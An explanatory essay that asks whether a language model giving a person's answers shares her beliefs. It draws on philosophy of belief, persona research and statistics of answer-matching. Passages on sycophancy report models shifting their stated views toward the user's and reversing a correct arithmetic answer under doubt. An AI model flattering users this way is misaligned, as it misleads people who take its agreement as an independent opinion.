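# Does an AI model that gives a person's answers think what that person thinks?

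## What does it mean to say that a model thinks what I think?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text. People use them, through assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to discuss politics, work and private life. Some users say that the model "thinks what I think", because it gives the same answer and reasons they would give. This can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others.

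Suppose Ana believes her city should close its centre to cars. She asks her friend Ben whether it should, and he says yes. She then asks a language model the same question. It also answers yes, and it gives the two reasons Ana would have given, cleaner air and safer streets.

Ana can infer a good deal from Ben's answer that he did not tell her. He will probably give his brother the same answer next week. He would likely sign a petition, grumble if the council dropped the plan, and favour wider pavements. He probably held the view before she asked. None of this is certain, since Ben may have given that answer only to keep the evening pleasant, and plenty of people never act on their opinions. But these are reasonable inferences, because Ana knows Ben and knows roughly what people who talk this way are like.

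Ana has no such backing for the model. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, describes a similar case. Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, then asks BOT, a fictional question-answering system, and both answer "Burundi". Alice might say that both of them knew. Shanahan worries that talk of knowing and believing brings expectations with it, and that among humans those expectations rest on a mutual understanding based on a common evolutionary history. That basis is missing with BOT. A model might still meet the same expectations, but somebody would have to check, whereas Ana can presume from the start that Ben does.

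### Four readings of the claim

The least Ana could mean is that the model gives the same answers as she does to the questions she asked. This is an output match. She can confirm it by reading the answers, but almost anything could lie behind them. Ben might say yes to end the conversation. Or he might take "the centre" to be the two streets around the cathedral, while Ana means everything inside the ring road. Either way, he does not believe what she believes. The model might have answered differently if she had asked again, or the slant of her question might have influenced its yes. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to shift its stated view towards the view of the person it is talking to.

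She could mean that they hold the same belief. Suppose Ben is sincere and has the same streets in mind. The two friends now agree, but their reasons may be unrelated. Ana wants cleaner air for her asthmatic daughter, while Ben wants tables on the pavement outside his café. They might discover this difference if the council offered to let electric cars in, which could satisfy Ana but would not satisfy Ben. Philosophers dispute whether a model can hold beliefs at all, but if it can, it could also share Ana's belief for unrelated reasons. A model might have a settled tendency to favour car-free centres because its training text was full of articles supporting them, whatever reasons it lists for Ana.

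Sharing reasons is therefore a further claim, and stated reasons are poor evidence for it. Ben may cite air quality because it sounds better than café tables. A model can print Ana's reasons in the same order she gives them even if something else produced its answer. The claim is worth making only if the same considerations actually lead both the model and Ana to the view.

Two people who hold the same view for the same reason can still respond differently to new evidence. Suppose Ben, like Ana, wants the centre closed for the sake of cleaner air. Then a study finds that the closure would push the traffic, and its exhaust, into a poorer district to the east. Ana withdraws her support. Ben keeps his, because he distrusts traffic forecasts or gives more weight to the number of people who live in the centre. Their dispositions differed even before the study. A disposition is a standing tendency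 to say, infer, choose or feel certain things across many circumstances, including ones that never arise. A person's dispositions to change their mind are among the most revealing. A model given Ana's reason may argue well from it and still respond to the study as Ben does, or drop the view when Ana merely sounds doubtful.

So Ana could mean, at most, that the model's dispositions match hers, so that it would answer, infer, choose and change its mind as she would, even on questions not yet asked. No friend matches her completely, and Ana herself may not match who she was last spring. The claim therefore makes sense only as a matter of degree and over some range of topics. For example, Ben might match her closely on transport but hardly at all on taxes.

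### When a difference is useful

How much of this matters depends on how Ana wants to use the agreement. A difference between Ben and the model matters if it changes what she should predict, trust or delegate.

If Ben formed his view before Ana spoke, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. An answer produced by her own wording is no evidence, whether it comes from the model or from Ben being polite. Suppose the city sends out a consultation form with forty questions on topics such as delivery hours, disabled parking and night buses, and Ana has no time to fill it in. Whether she can hand it to Ben or the model depends on how well either would predict her answers, and one matching yes is little evidence of that. The fact that Ben runs on neurons and the model on silicon is useful in this sense only if it affects a prediction, how much to trust an answer, or which tasks to delegate.

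In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a reason for this practical approach. He argues that people care what others believe because they care how others would act, what they would feel and what they would infer. Feeling belongs on that list, but it shows a limit of the practical test. Ana may value Ben's agreement partly as company, because he hopes for the same thing and will share her disappointment if it fails. If she wants that from agreement, she can find a difference between Ben and the model even where no prediction depends on it.

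### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple computing units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it on text, often trillions of words. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the network is given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A training program then adjusts the weights over millions or billions of examples to reduce the error. The result of this stage, a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Given Ana's question, it might continue with a second question or an angry letter from a shopkeeper.

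To make an assistant, developers train the network further on sample requests with good replies, and then on people's rankings of its answers. This kind of further training is called fine-tuning, and it has other uses too, such as making a model write like one particular person. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, propose that a base model learns to write as many characters because its training text is full of people. The later training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies the user reads. They are unsure how complete this account is. Still, it bears on Ana's case, because the network that produced her yes can also write a rousing speech for the taxi drivers who oppose the plan. "The model's view" therefore has to mean the view of a particular persona, the character the model speaks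 as, and that persona depends on the prompt as well as the training.

When Ana types her question, the network receives one long text. It usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the company running the service that users do not normally see, followed by the conversation so far. Shanahan's BOT used a simple version of this format, in which a hidden prefix described BOT as clever and knowledgeable and gave a few sample exchanges, and Alice's question came at the end. The model's weights usually do not change during a conversation. So unless Ana has published enough to appear in the training text, any information the model has about her must be in that input, either because she typed it or because the service added it from earlier chats.

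The program then picks the next token, typically by a random draw weighted by the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this sampling, the same question can get different answers. When Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 4.5 in early 2025 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes said yes, sometimes said no and sometimes refused to choose. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how sampling affects judgements of probability. They had two models reason about the same case several separate times, and after each piece of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the numbers for a case was associated with which piece of reasoning came before, so chance differences early in the text can affect the later answer. Ben's moods vary too, but he remembers on Tuesday which side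 he took on Monday, whereas a model in a new conversation has no record of the last one unless the service supplies it.

As a model turns its input into an answer, its units compute numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns in these activations that control a model's character traits. Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read a property from the activations, such as whether the model treats a sentence as true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. To show that the model uses it, researchers need to alter the activations and observe the effect on the output.

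### Two opening positions

Some philosophers hold that sharing a belief can only be a matter of having the right pattern of behaviour. An early source is Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which concerns systems whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Schwitzgebel defends a broader version that includes conscious feelings and inferences as well as outward behaviour. On this version, for Ana to believe that the centre should close is for her to be disposed, other things being equal, to say so when asked, vote for it, be pleased when the barriers go up, conclude that the buses will need more money, and so on. The underlying mechanism does not matter as long as it supports these dispositions, just as we call Ben an extravert without inspecting his brain.

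In his main argument, Schwitzgebel asks the reader to imagine two friends who act, feel and infer alike but whose minds work differently inside. Someone might insist that the first "believes" and the second merely "schmelieves". People would soon need a third word for what the friends have in common, and they would use it nearly everywhere they now use "belief". This seems a good argument against treating inner architecture as decisive in itself. But one matching answer doesn't establish a shared belief, because the friends match across a wide pattern of action, feeling and inference. In 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that language models wavered too much to meet even a purely behavioural standard in general, although they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France.

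Newer evidence is more favourable to the models. Smolin and Wilder put 16 differently worded questions and decisions to each of several models, on 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They inferred one number, a degree of belief, from some of a model's responses to a case and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining responses correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Weaker models did much worse. All of these were judgements about matters of fact, so we don't know how a model would do on questions about what a city ought to do. The experiment also predicts a model's responses from its own other responses, so it can help show whether the model has a stable view for Ana to share, but not whether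 Ana holds that view.

Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that the models believe anything. Such a sceptic holds that a model only reproduces the words of people who have beliefs. Shanahan contrasts Bob, who knows that Alice is asking, wants to inform her, and could look the matter up or argue it out, with BOT, which produces a likely continuation of a text. Fine-tuning changes this less than one might expect. In Shanahan's example, a raw model asked about a divisive politician would offer either praise or abuse, while a model fine-tuned on human preferences would give a bland answer because raters approved of bland answers. By the same reasoning, the model answers Ana's question about cars with likely words that raters would like, and it would be odd to call those words an opinion.

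Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only when certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, Ana gets the same string of letters from the model as from Ben, but not the same answer.

Against Shanahan, Millière and Buckner argue that we can't infer everything a system can do from how developers trained it. A network trained to predict tokens may have acquired other abilities along the way, and we can find out only by studying the trained network. Shanahan never claimed that a system built on a language model could not in principle have beliefs. He found talk of beliefs more compelling for a whole system that consults outside sources and corrects itself. Many of today's assistants at least search the web, which the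 BOT of 2022 did not.

People are inconsistent too, but not always in the same ways as models. In Jessica's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue on a statistics blog, a speaker protests that human beliefs are also unstable and that what people report depends on how one asks them. This is fair, and Ben may well have taken his opinion from a newspaper column. But Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and reversed itself. People seldom do that with simple sums. Ana has a lifetime's practice in allowing for human inconsistency, and it will help her less with the model.

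We can postpone the dispute over the word "thinks" by talking about "quasi-beliefs", a term used in the Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, an announcement of a talk by the philosopher David Chalmers. A quasi-belief is a state that an observer can ascribe to a system from its behaviour, leaving open whether it is a real belief. Chalmers assigns such states to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On that view, if Ben opens the same app on his own phone and asks about the cars, he is consulting a different entity from the one that agreed with Ana.

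## Can a language model hold a belief that a person also holds?

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is. Ana's friend Ben counts as a believer on every account below, but whether the model counts as one depends on which account is right.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

If belief is a pattern of dispositions to act, feel and infer, as Schwitzgebel holds, then Ana and Ben can both believe that the centre should close without having identical dispositions or similar brains. Each only has to fit the pattern well enough, and Ana may do so by writing to her councillor while Ben grumbles. Schwitzgebel points out that on a purely behavioural version of the view, even a thing made of solid balsa wood would have this belief if it always acted as a believer does.

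Schwitzgebel's own version is stricter, because it counts conscious experiences as part of the pattern. If the model feels nothing when the barriers go up, it lacks a large part of what makes Ben a believer, however well it talks. Schwitzgebel would call such a system an in-between case at best. He also expects experts to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious, so Ana may never get a settled answer under this version.

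He therefore offers a substitute, "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. A model has the belief* that the centre should close if the model's output meets some loose conditions. Its answers consistently favour closure when someone asks directly. They often favour closure, or fit with it, when the matter bears on another question, such as how many buses the city will need. The model rarely outputs the opposite view or a statement that it doesn't know. Its output includes the obvious consequences of the view when they are relevant. This pattern stays fairly stable until someone presents evidence against the closure. Ana's single yes is slight evidence that the model answers consistently when asked directly, but no evidence that it meets the other conditions.

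Models from early 2025 could get even simple facts wrong. Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted along the row and changed its answer to cobalt in the same reply. Newer models seem steadier on facts, but Ana's question is more like his waffles and eggs example than his chemistry question, because it has no textbook answer.

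Schwitzgebel requires only that the ascription be good enough for the purpose at hand. He predicts that people will drop the asterisk anyway. A nurse who works with a robot will say that it "thinks" the pills are in the second drawer, because that is the quickest way to explain why it rolls there. If usage goes that way, "the model believes what I believe" may become plainly true. Ana would still learn less from it than she learns today from the same sentence about Ben, because it would no longer imply that anyone feels anything.

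### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

According to interpretationism, a view held by Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that a hypothesis explains behaviour well if it predicts accurately, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to apply. The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails, because we can't tell when the apple wants this except by seeing it fall. The hypothesis that a woman buys coffee because she wants it does better, because we can use it to predict that she will stop after a few cups and want more tomorrow.

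They think that language models plausibly pass. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may add that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Explaining these answers by the model's weights and training text would be correct but unmanageable, whereas the hypothesis that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history predicts most of them at once. Wildly inconsistent answers to every question would refute the hypothesis, but some invention does not. If the model makes up a post at Harvard for Lu and then places Lu's office in Cambridge, a belief that Lu works at Harvard still explains the answer about Cambridge.

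Ana's difficulty is that the model's yes has rival explanations. Suppose she began by complaining about the traffic. The model could have said yes because it believes that the centre should close, or because it tends to agree with whoever is asking. These explanations predict different answers to a taxi driver who begins by complaining about the plan. If the model tells him that the centre should stay open, an interpretationist should ascribe to it something like a desire to please, and no belief about cars. Ben might be a flatterer too, but Ana can judge that from having watched him with other people.

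According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman propose that a chatbot is predictable if we take it to want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve whatever goals the prompt specifies. These desires can conflict when the chatbot answers Ana's question. Its yes is evidence of a belief about cars if it is trying to be honest, but may not be if it is trying to be helpful.

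According to interpretationism, Ana and the model share a belief if the best explanation of each one's behavior includes ascribing that belief to them. If it does, no further fact about their internal workings could show that Ana really has the belief and the model does not. Many people will think this view ascribes beliefs too readily.

Chalmers's notion of a quasi-belief avoids that last step because it concerns only how we can interpret a system's behaviour. In a talk announced by the Simons Foundation, he also ascribes quasi-desires to language models. Ben has the quasi-belief that the centre should close, and presumably the real belief too. Saying that a model has the same quasi-belief doesn't settle whether it has the real one, or whether real belief needs consciousness, a certain inner structure or anything else beyond behaviour. But the model's behaviour must still meet the same standard,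 so a model that reverses itself whenever Ana sounds doubtful has no settled quasi-belief for her to share.

### Belief as an inner representation

Jerry Fodor treated behaviour as evidence of belief and thought the belief itself was something inside the believer. On this view, called representationalism, Ben believes that the centre should close if his brain contains a representation with that content, and that representation combines with others in his reasoning and, together with his desires, causes what he does. Ben and Ana share the belief if each has such a representation with the same content. It doesn't matter what the representations are made of, just as a hardback and a computer file can contain the same novel.

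Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, recalls Fodor's argument that beliefs and desires must be real structures in people's brains because they explain people's behavior so well. One could make the same argument about language models, since we predict their behavior in the same terms. Shevlin also warns that models learn from text in which people constantly mention what they think and feel, so they would produce such talk whether or not they had any such states. If the model answers yes to Ana and adds "I really believe this", the addition is therefore little further evidence that it believes its answer.

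This makes evidence from inside the network more valuable. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, gather conditions from several theories of representation and argue that language models meet them all. An internal state that represents something should carry information about it and mirror its structure. The state should also help to cause the system's behaviour and take part in recognisable reasoning. Its usefulness should come from a process of selection, such as evolution in animals, and Goldstein and Levinstein think that training fills this role for a model.

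Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a description of the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves, and the game has far too many possible positions for it to have memorised them. The researchers then trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite studies in which a model's outputs depended on its internal states, so the model was using the information in them.

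Goldstein and Levinstein are more hesitant about whether chatbots have a robust disposition to act, which almost every theory of belief also requires. The question is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough that the pursuit of goals best explains them. In their view, the way models behave in games suggests that they have plans, but the evidence is inconclusive.

Their case for representation seems strong, but it seems harder to apply to Ana's belief than to a square on a board. An internal state can track whether a street is closed. It is much less clear how any state, in a brain or a network, could carry information about whether the street *ought* to be closed. A model can also represent a claim without accepting it, since it has to represent the closure plan to write the taxi drivers' speech against it. A representationalist therefore needs a way to tell which representations are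 beliefs, and Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four criteria.

Shanahan's caution that a system doesn't tell anyone anything merely by continuing text still applies to Othello-GPT. The model may well track the board, but producing legal moves is different from trying to win or informing an opponent. Shevlin would resist drawing too much from this. He borrows from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that the same system can be correctly described by the task it performs, the procedure it follows, or the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Describing a network as a word predictor therefore doesn't rule out also describing it in terms of beliefs, just as describing Ben's neurons doesn't rule out describing him that way.

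Shevlin still thinks that whether some mental words apply to something depends partly on how it works inside. Our idea of nausea includes particular bodily processes, so a machine could not be nauseous merely by acting sick. He suggests that belief depends much less on such details. If he is right, the model could share Ana's belief that the centre should close, yet be unable to share her disappointment when the council votes the plan down.

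### Belief as a commitment one answers for

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom starts from what people do when they make claims to one another, and he treats a belief as, roughly, the kind of commitment a person takes on by making a claim. When Ben says that the centre should close, he lets Ana repeat it on his authority and takes on a duty to defend it if someone challenges him. He also commits himself to its consequences, including some he hasn't thought of. If the closure would cost the city its parking fees, Ana can ask him how to replace the money. Listeners keep score of what each speaker has committed himself to and whether he is entitled to it. On this view, a parrot that squawks "red" at red things believes nothing about them, because it doesn't grasp what follows from a thing's being red or what this rules out.

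On this account, two people share a belief if they have undertaken the same commitment. The model comes closer to undertaking one than the parrot does. If Ana asks how the city should replace the parking fees, the model will propose something, and if she challenges its claim about air quality, it will defend or withdraw the claim. But it has no standing to lose. If Ben tells Ana yes and his brother no, the two of them can compare his answers and ask him to explain the difference. A model usually remembers nothing from earlier conversations, so its commitments last at most as long as the conversation.

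A defender of the model might reply that other people do the scorekeeping, and that we could choose to hold a model, or the company behind it, to its answers. But holding a company responsible for a view would not give the model that view. Brandom's standard is also demanding for human beings. A toddler who looks for her ball under the sofa seems to believe it is there, and she doesn't have to justify this to anyone. Perhaps the model lacks only the kind of belief that adults are expected to justify.

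### Do the model's words mean what Ana's mean?

On all of these accounts, Ana and the model share a belief only if they believe the same thing, and identical sentences do not guarantee this. Hilary Putnam made the point in 1975 with a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. In 1750, nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts and feelings about what they each called "water", yet the man on Earth was talking about H2O and his double about XYZ. What a word refers to therefore depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. Tyler Burge and others extended this conclusion from words to beliefs.

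Language models make a version of the experiment easy to run. Suppose a second Ana lives in another city and types exactly the same question about "the centre", and the service adds nothing about where either woman lives. The network receives the same text both times and computes the same probabilities. But if the replies refer to any place, one refers to the centre of Ana's city and the other to the centre of her double's. Something outside the network must determine which city each reply refers to. What Ben's words refer to also depends on his surroundings, but he has walked the streets in question, while the model has only Ana's phrase to work from.

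Mandelkern and Linzen, whose argument Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, think that borrowing a phrase can be enough to share its meaning. In their example, Lucy has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credited him with a proof by Gödel. When she repeats it, she still says something false about Peano, because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. A model likewise picks up words from text in which they have long histories of use. If borrowing works this way, the model may even match Ana's meaning better than Ben does, because Ben has his own idea of the centre, the streets around the cathedral, while the model may take over hers.

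Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing requires an intention to borrow. As Saul Kripke observed, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. They argue that intentions also determine what other words mean. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. If it is actually a piece of sports equipment, most people would judge that she said something false, even though "bat" can also mean the equipment. She needn't have thought about her choice of word, because it is enough that her concept of the animal led her to use it.

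They give several reasons for denying that a model has anything comparable. The software that splits text into tokens is designed for efficiency, and it often splits text in places that don't match the boundaries between meaningful units. The same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and they see no sign that it registers its numbers as language. They also claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about.

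That last claim holds only where the text enters the network. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each token starts with a fixed vector, but every layer then updates it with information from the preceding text. So the vector for "bat" can end up different in a passage about cricket than in one about caves. Without the claim about "bat", Hattiangadi and Schoubye have less reason to deny that a model has something like Sita's two concepts. They could still object that one can interpret any set of vectors in endless ways, but one could say the same about patterns of neurons.

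There is also some evidence of states that work like intentions. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to add a rhyming line to "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern of activity that stood for "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the line and influenced the words leading up to "rabbit". This resembles an intention to reach a word, but the study does not establish the further intention to mean a certain animal by it.

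A model's words might have meaning even if the model has no intentions of its own. Lederman and Mahowald give the example of a page from a biography of Shakespeare that blows into a photocopier. The copy still refers to Shakespeare because its words trace back to somebody who meant them. They argue that newly composed text can inherit meaning too. The model takes its words from human writing, and it produces intelligible sentences because its training text was intelligible, whereas it would output gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish.

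Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the model responds only to statistical patterns that go along with meaning. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts could end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. But someone who accepts Putnam's conclusion can accept this example too, because the outputs would be identical strings with different meanings, like "water" on the two planets.

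There is a reasonable case that the model's sentence "the centre should close to cars" means the same as Ana's. But that isn't enough to show that the model shares her belief, because a sentence in a pamphlet could also mean the same as Ana's, and a pamphlet has no beliefs.

Lederman and Mahowald also give a reason to think that models do more than copy. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and relate some facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if no earlier text used that name for him, it cannot have inherited its reference from the training data. They consider whether the reference might come instead from the people who rated the model's answers, the model's creators,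 the user or the reader, and find a problem with each. If readers could confer meaning, for example, a frog that croaked only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounded like "rain", would be speaking English.

The easiest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre, as a person would. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, in the undemanding sense interpretationists give those terms. They also have some sympathy with the opposite response, that most model text inherits its meaning but these invented names have no meaning.

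Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the appearance of meaning differently. They say that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the text and supply the meaning themselves. If they are right, Ana would be agreeing with something she had read into the reply. She could still learn from the reply, since the pretence often leads readers to true beliefs, but she would be wrong to treat it as a second opinion.

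### Which thing would hold the belief?

A belief needs a holder, and "the model" could refer to several things. Suppose Ana tells an assistant that a trial closure in a nearby city cut pollution by a third, and it concludes that her own city centre should close to cars. At the same moment, a taxi driver tells the same assistant that the trial left pollution unchanged and ruined several shops, and it concludes that the centre should stay open. The trial took place after the model was trained, so the assistant has only their word for what happened. Whether the model agrees with Ana may depend on what "the model" refers to.

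According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers does not think the trained model holds beliefs, because it is strictly speaking an abstract mathematical function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. The hardware doesn't fit either, because a server in New York may process Ana's question and one in Texas her follow-up, while each handles other people's conversations at the same time. His preferred candidate is the thread, the series of computations that carries one conversation forward, even if the service switches models partway through. On this view there is no contradiction at nine o'clock, because the thread that agrees with Ana is not the one that agrees with the taxi driver.

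Beckmann and Butlin doubt that a thread survives a change of model. As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token and reuses them later. A different model cannot use these results and has to compute its own from the transcript. If it took over from Claude after the words "His hunger", it might aim for a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin would therefore say that Ana had talked to two minds, and she could not assume that the second held the first one's beliefs.

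The philosopher Jonathan Birch is more sceptical. He calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion because he thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin point to the stored results as another connection, and they tested how much these matter in a small experiment on an open model, Qwen 3 32B. They gave it a conversation in which the assistant had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. Then they altered the stored results for the assistant's own past words without changing the transcript, and asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "language model" every time with the alteration, and a "ghost in the machine" every time without it. They call this preliminary, but it suggests that the model carries more through a conversation than the text Ana can read.

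On the role-play view, which Shanahan and two colleagues developed in 2023, we should treat both of the assistant's replies as the words of characters. We can say that the character who talks to Ana believes in the closure, as we might of a character in a novel, without supposing that anyone really believes it. The contradiction is then no more troubling than one between two parts played by the same actor. Shevlin raises a difficulty that Shanahan and his colleagues also recognise. A human actor has real intentions, which explain why the character's behaviour makes sense. If nobody is playing the assistant, something else has to explain why its behaviour makes sense. Patterns in human writing might be enough to explain a base model that drifts from voice to voice, but Shevlin finds them a less satisfying explanation for an assistant that keeps one character while it searches the web and examines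 pictures.

Beckmann and Butlin think that this steady character might itself hold the beliefs. On their model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms that produce a model's behaviour when a particular persona is active. The helpful assistant would be one mind, present at once on every server that runs the model. They present this view as a serious candidate but do not claim to have established it. In support, they cite a study in which Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and compared the activations. Four dimensions captured 70 per cent of the variation between roles in one model, but another model needed nineteen. In all three, the most important dimension ran from assistant-like roles to fantastical ones. The view also requires personas to occupy separate regions with natural boundaries, and the evidence for that is partial.

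Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a persona from a role it plays. They report experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models played historical figures convincingly while the models' internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. So if Ana asks the assistant to answer as Ana, her opinions may belong only to the role it is playing.

On the model-persona view, the assistant at nine o'clock believes both that the centre should close and that it should not. Beckmann and Butlin find this kind of conflict less serious than it may appear. A person can believe one thing in March and the opposite in June because of what she learned in between. The assistant's conversations all start from the same point, and they differ because different people tell the assistant different things.

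The comparison is fair, but a person eventually has to reconcile his beliefs. If Ben heard one report from Ana and another from his brother, he would notice the conflict and have to decide which to trust. The assistant's conversations are normally separate, so it never faces that decision. If it says yes only because of Ana's report, she shares a belief, at most, with the assistant in that one conversation. To say that she agrees with the assistant itself, she would need to know that it would also have said yes to the taxi driver, before either of them had told it anything about the trial.

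## Why do matching answers not show matching dispositions?

Ana talked to the assistant once, about one plan, in her own words. To say that its dispositions match hers, she has to draw conclusions about conversations that nobody has had. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block writes that a disposition is, to a first approximation, a perhaps infinite set of conditionals that specify which output follows each input. We can picture this set as a table that pairs each situation with a response, and a test reveals only the rows that somebody tried.

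### Many tables share the same rows

Suppose each of the forty questions on the city's consultation form needs a yes or a no. Ana answers the first twenty, and the model gives the same twenty answers without seeing hers. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to answer the remaining twenty questions. All of them are compatible with the match so far, but only one is how Ana would answer.

The model's chance of finishing the form as Ana would is better than one in a million, because no sensible respondent would produce most of those patterns. Few people would ask for more night buses in one answer and for their abolition in the next, for example. But some sensible alternatives to Ana's views would still produce many of the same answers. Suppose Ana supports whatever reduces exhaust across the whole city, while the model favours whatever reduces it in the centre. They will agree about delivery hours,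 cycle lanes and parking charges, then disagree about the first proposal that pushes traffic into the poorer district to the east. A respondent that favours whatever the questioner seems to want could match Ana on all forty questions if she worded them herself.

A disposition covers situations that never arise, so two different dispositions can produce the same answers in the few situations a test covers. Matching answers therefore can't establish matching dispositions without some further reason to rule out the other dispositions that fit those answers. The model may still match Ana in every situation, and the same argument applies to Ben.

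### What a hundred matching answers can show

Random sampling can supply part of that further reason. Suppose Ana has a pool of several thousand yes/no questions about city policy. She draws 100 at random, and the model agrees with her on every one. If she and the model disagree on a share p of the pool, the chance of 100 agreements is about (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. With p at 3 per cent, that chance is about 4.8 per cent. Ana can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that she and the model disagree on less than about 3 per cent of the pool.

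The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions when there are many questions. With twenty matching answers, it is about 14 per cent. With only one, which is all Ana had at the start, she could rule out only disagreement rates above 95 per cent.

All of this depends on how Ana draws the questions. The first twenty questions on a form are not a random sample of the forty, because forms usually group questions by topic. The questions she thinks of during a chat are not a random sample from any pool, because she words them herself and often bases one on the answer to the last. If the pool is full of questions that nearly everyone answers alike, a run of matching answers shows little about Ana in particular.

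A model can also disagree with Ana rarely overall but consistently on one topic. Suppose 1 per cent of the questions in the pool concern plans that help the centre at the expense of poorer districts, and the model disagrees with her on all of these and no others. It would still have about a 37 per cent chance of matching all her answers on a random test of 100 questions. Ana might then rely on it for the questions on which she would most hate to be misrepresented.

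The calculation gives no limit for questions outside the pool. A hundred matches on transport do not show how the model would answer questions about taxes, or about a kind of vehicle that nobody has yet proposed.

### When the questions stop looking familiar

*Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, compared the moral judgement of language models and people in two experiments. The first used standard ethical stories from published datasets. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that models generally did better than non-expert humans on these, with GPT-4o significantly ahead on four of five measures. For the second, the researchers wrote new scenarios that mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. On these, several models did significantly worse than the humans, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much worse than in the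 first experiment at picking out the morally relevant facts.

The standard stories had made the task easier because somebody had already decided which facts to include. The models in these experiments are now old, and current ones may do better, but good performance on familiar questions clearly did not carry over here. That is also some reason for caution about much of the other evidence. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn that existing evaluations may not adequately assess the moral reasoning that models need to act as moral advisers or make ethical decisions on their own.

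A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposes better tests. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of co-author Joshua May's university, the paper separates moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it bases those answers on morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated knowing a language from using that knowledge on a particular occasion. In people, competence often explains performance.

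Something other than a matching disposition might explain why a model gives a person's answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the "facsimile problem" raised by Haas and colleagues, that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. The training text includes the well-known test questions and experts' discussions of them, so the model may be repeating a good answer from memory. Reading the answer closely may not help much in detecting imitation. In the experiments reported in *A moral Turing test*, participants did better than chance at telling whether a person or a model had written a justification, but they were right less than 75 per cent of the time.

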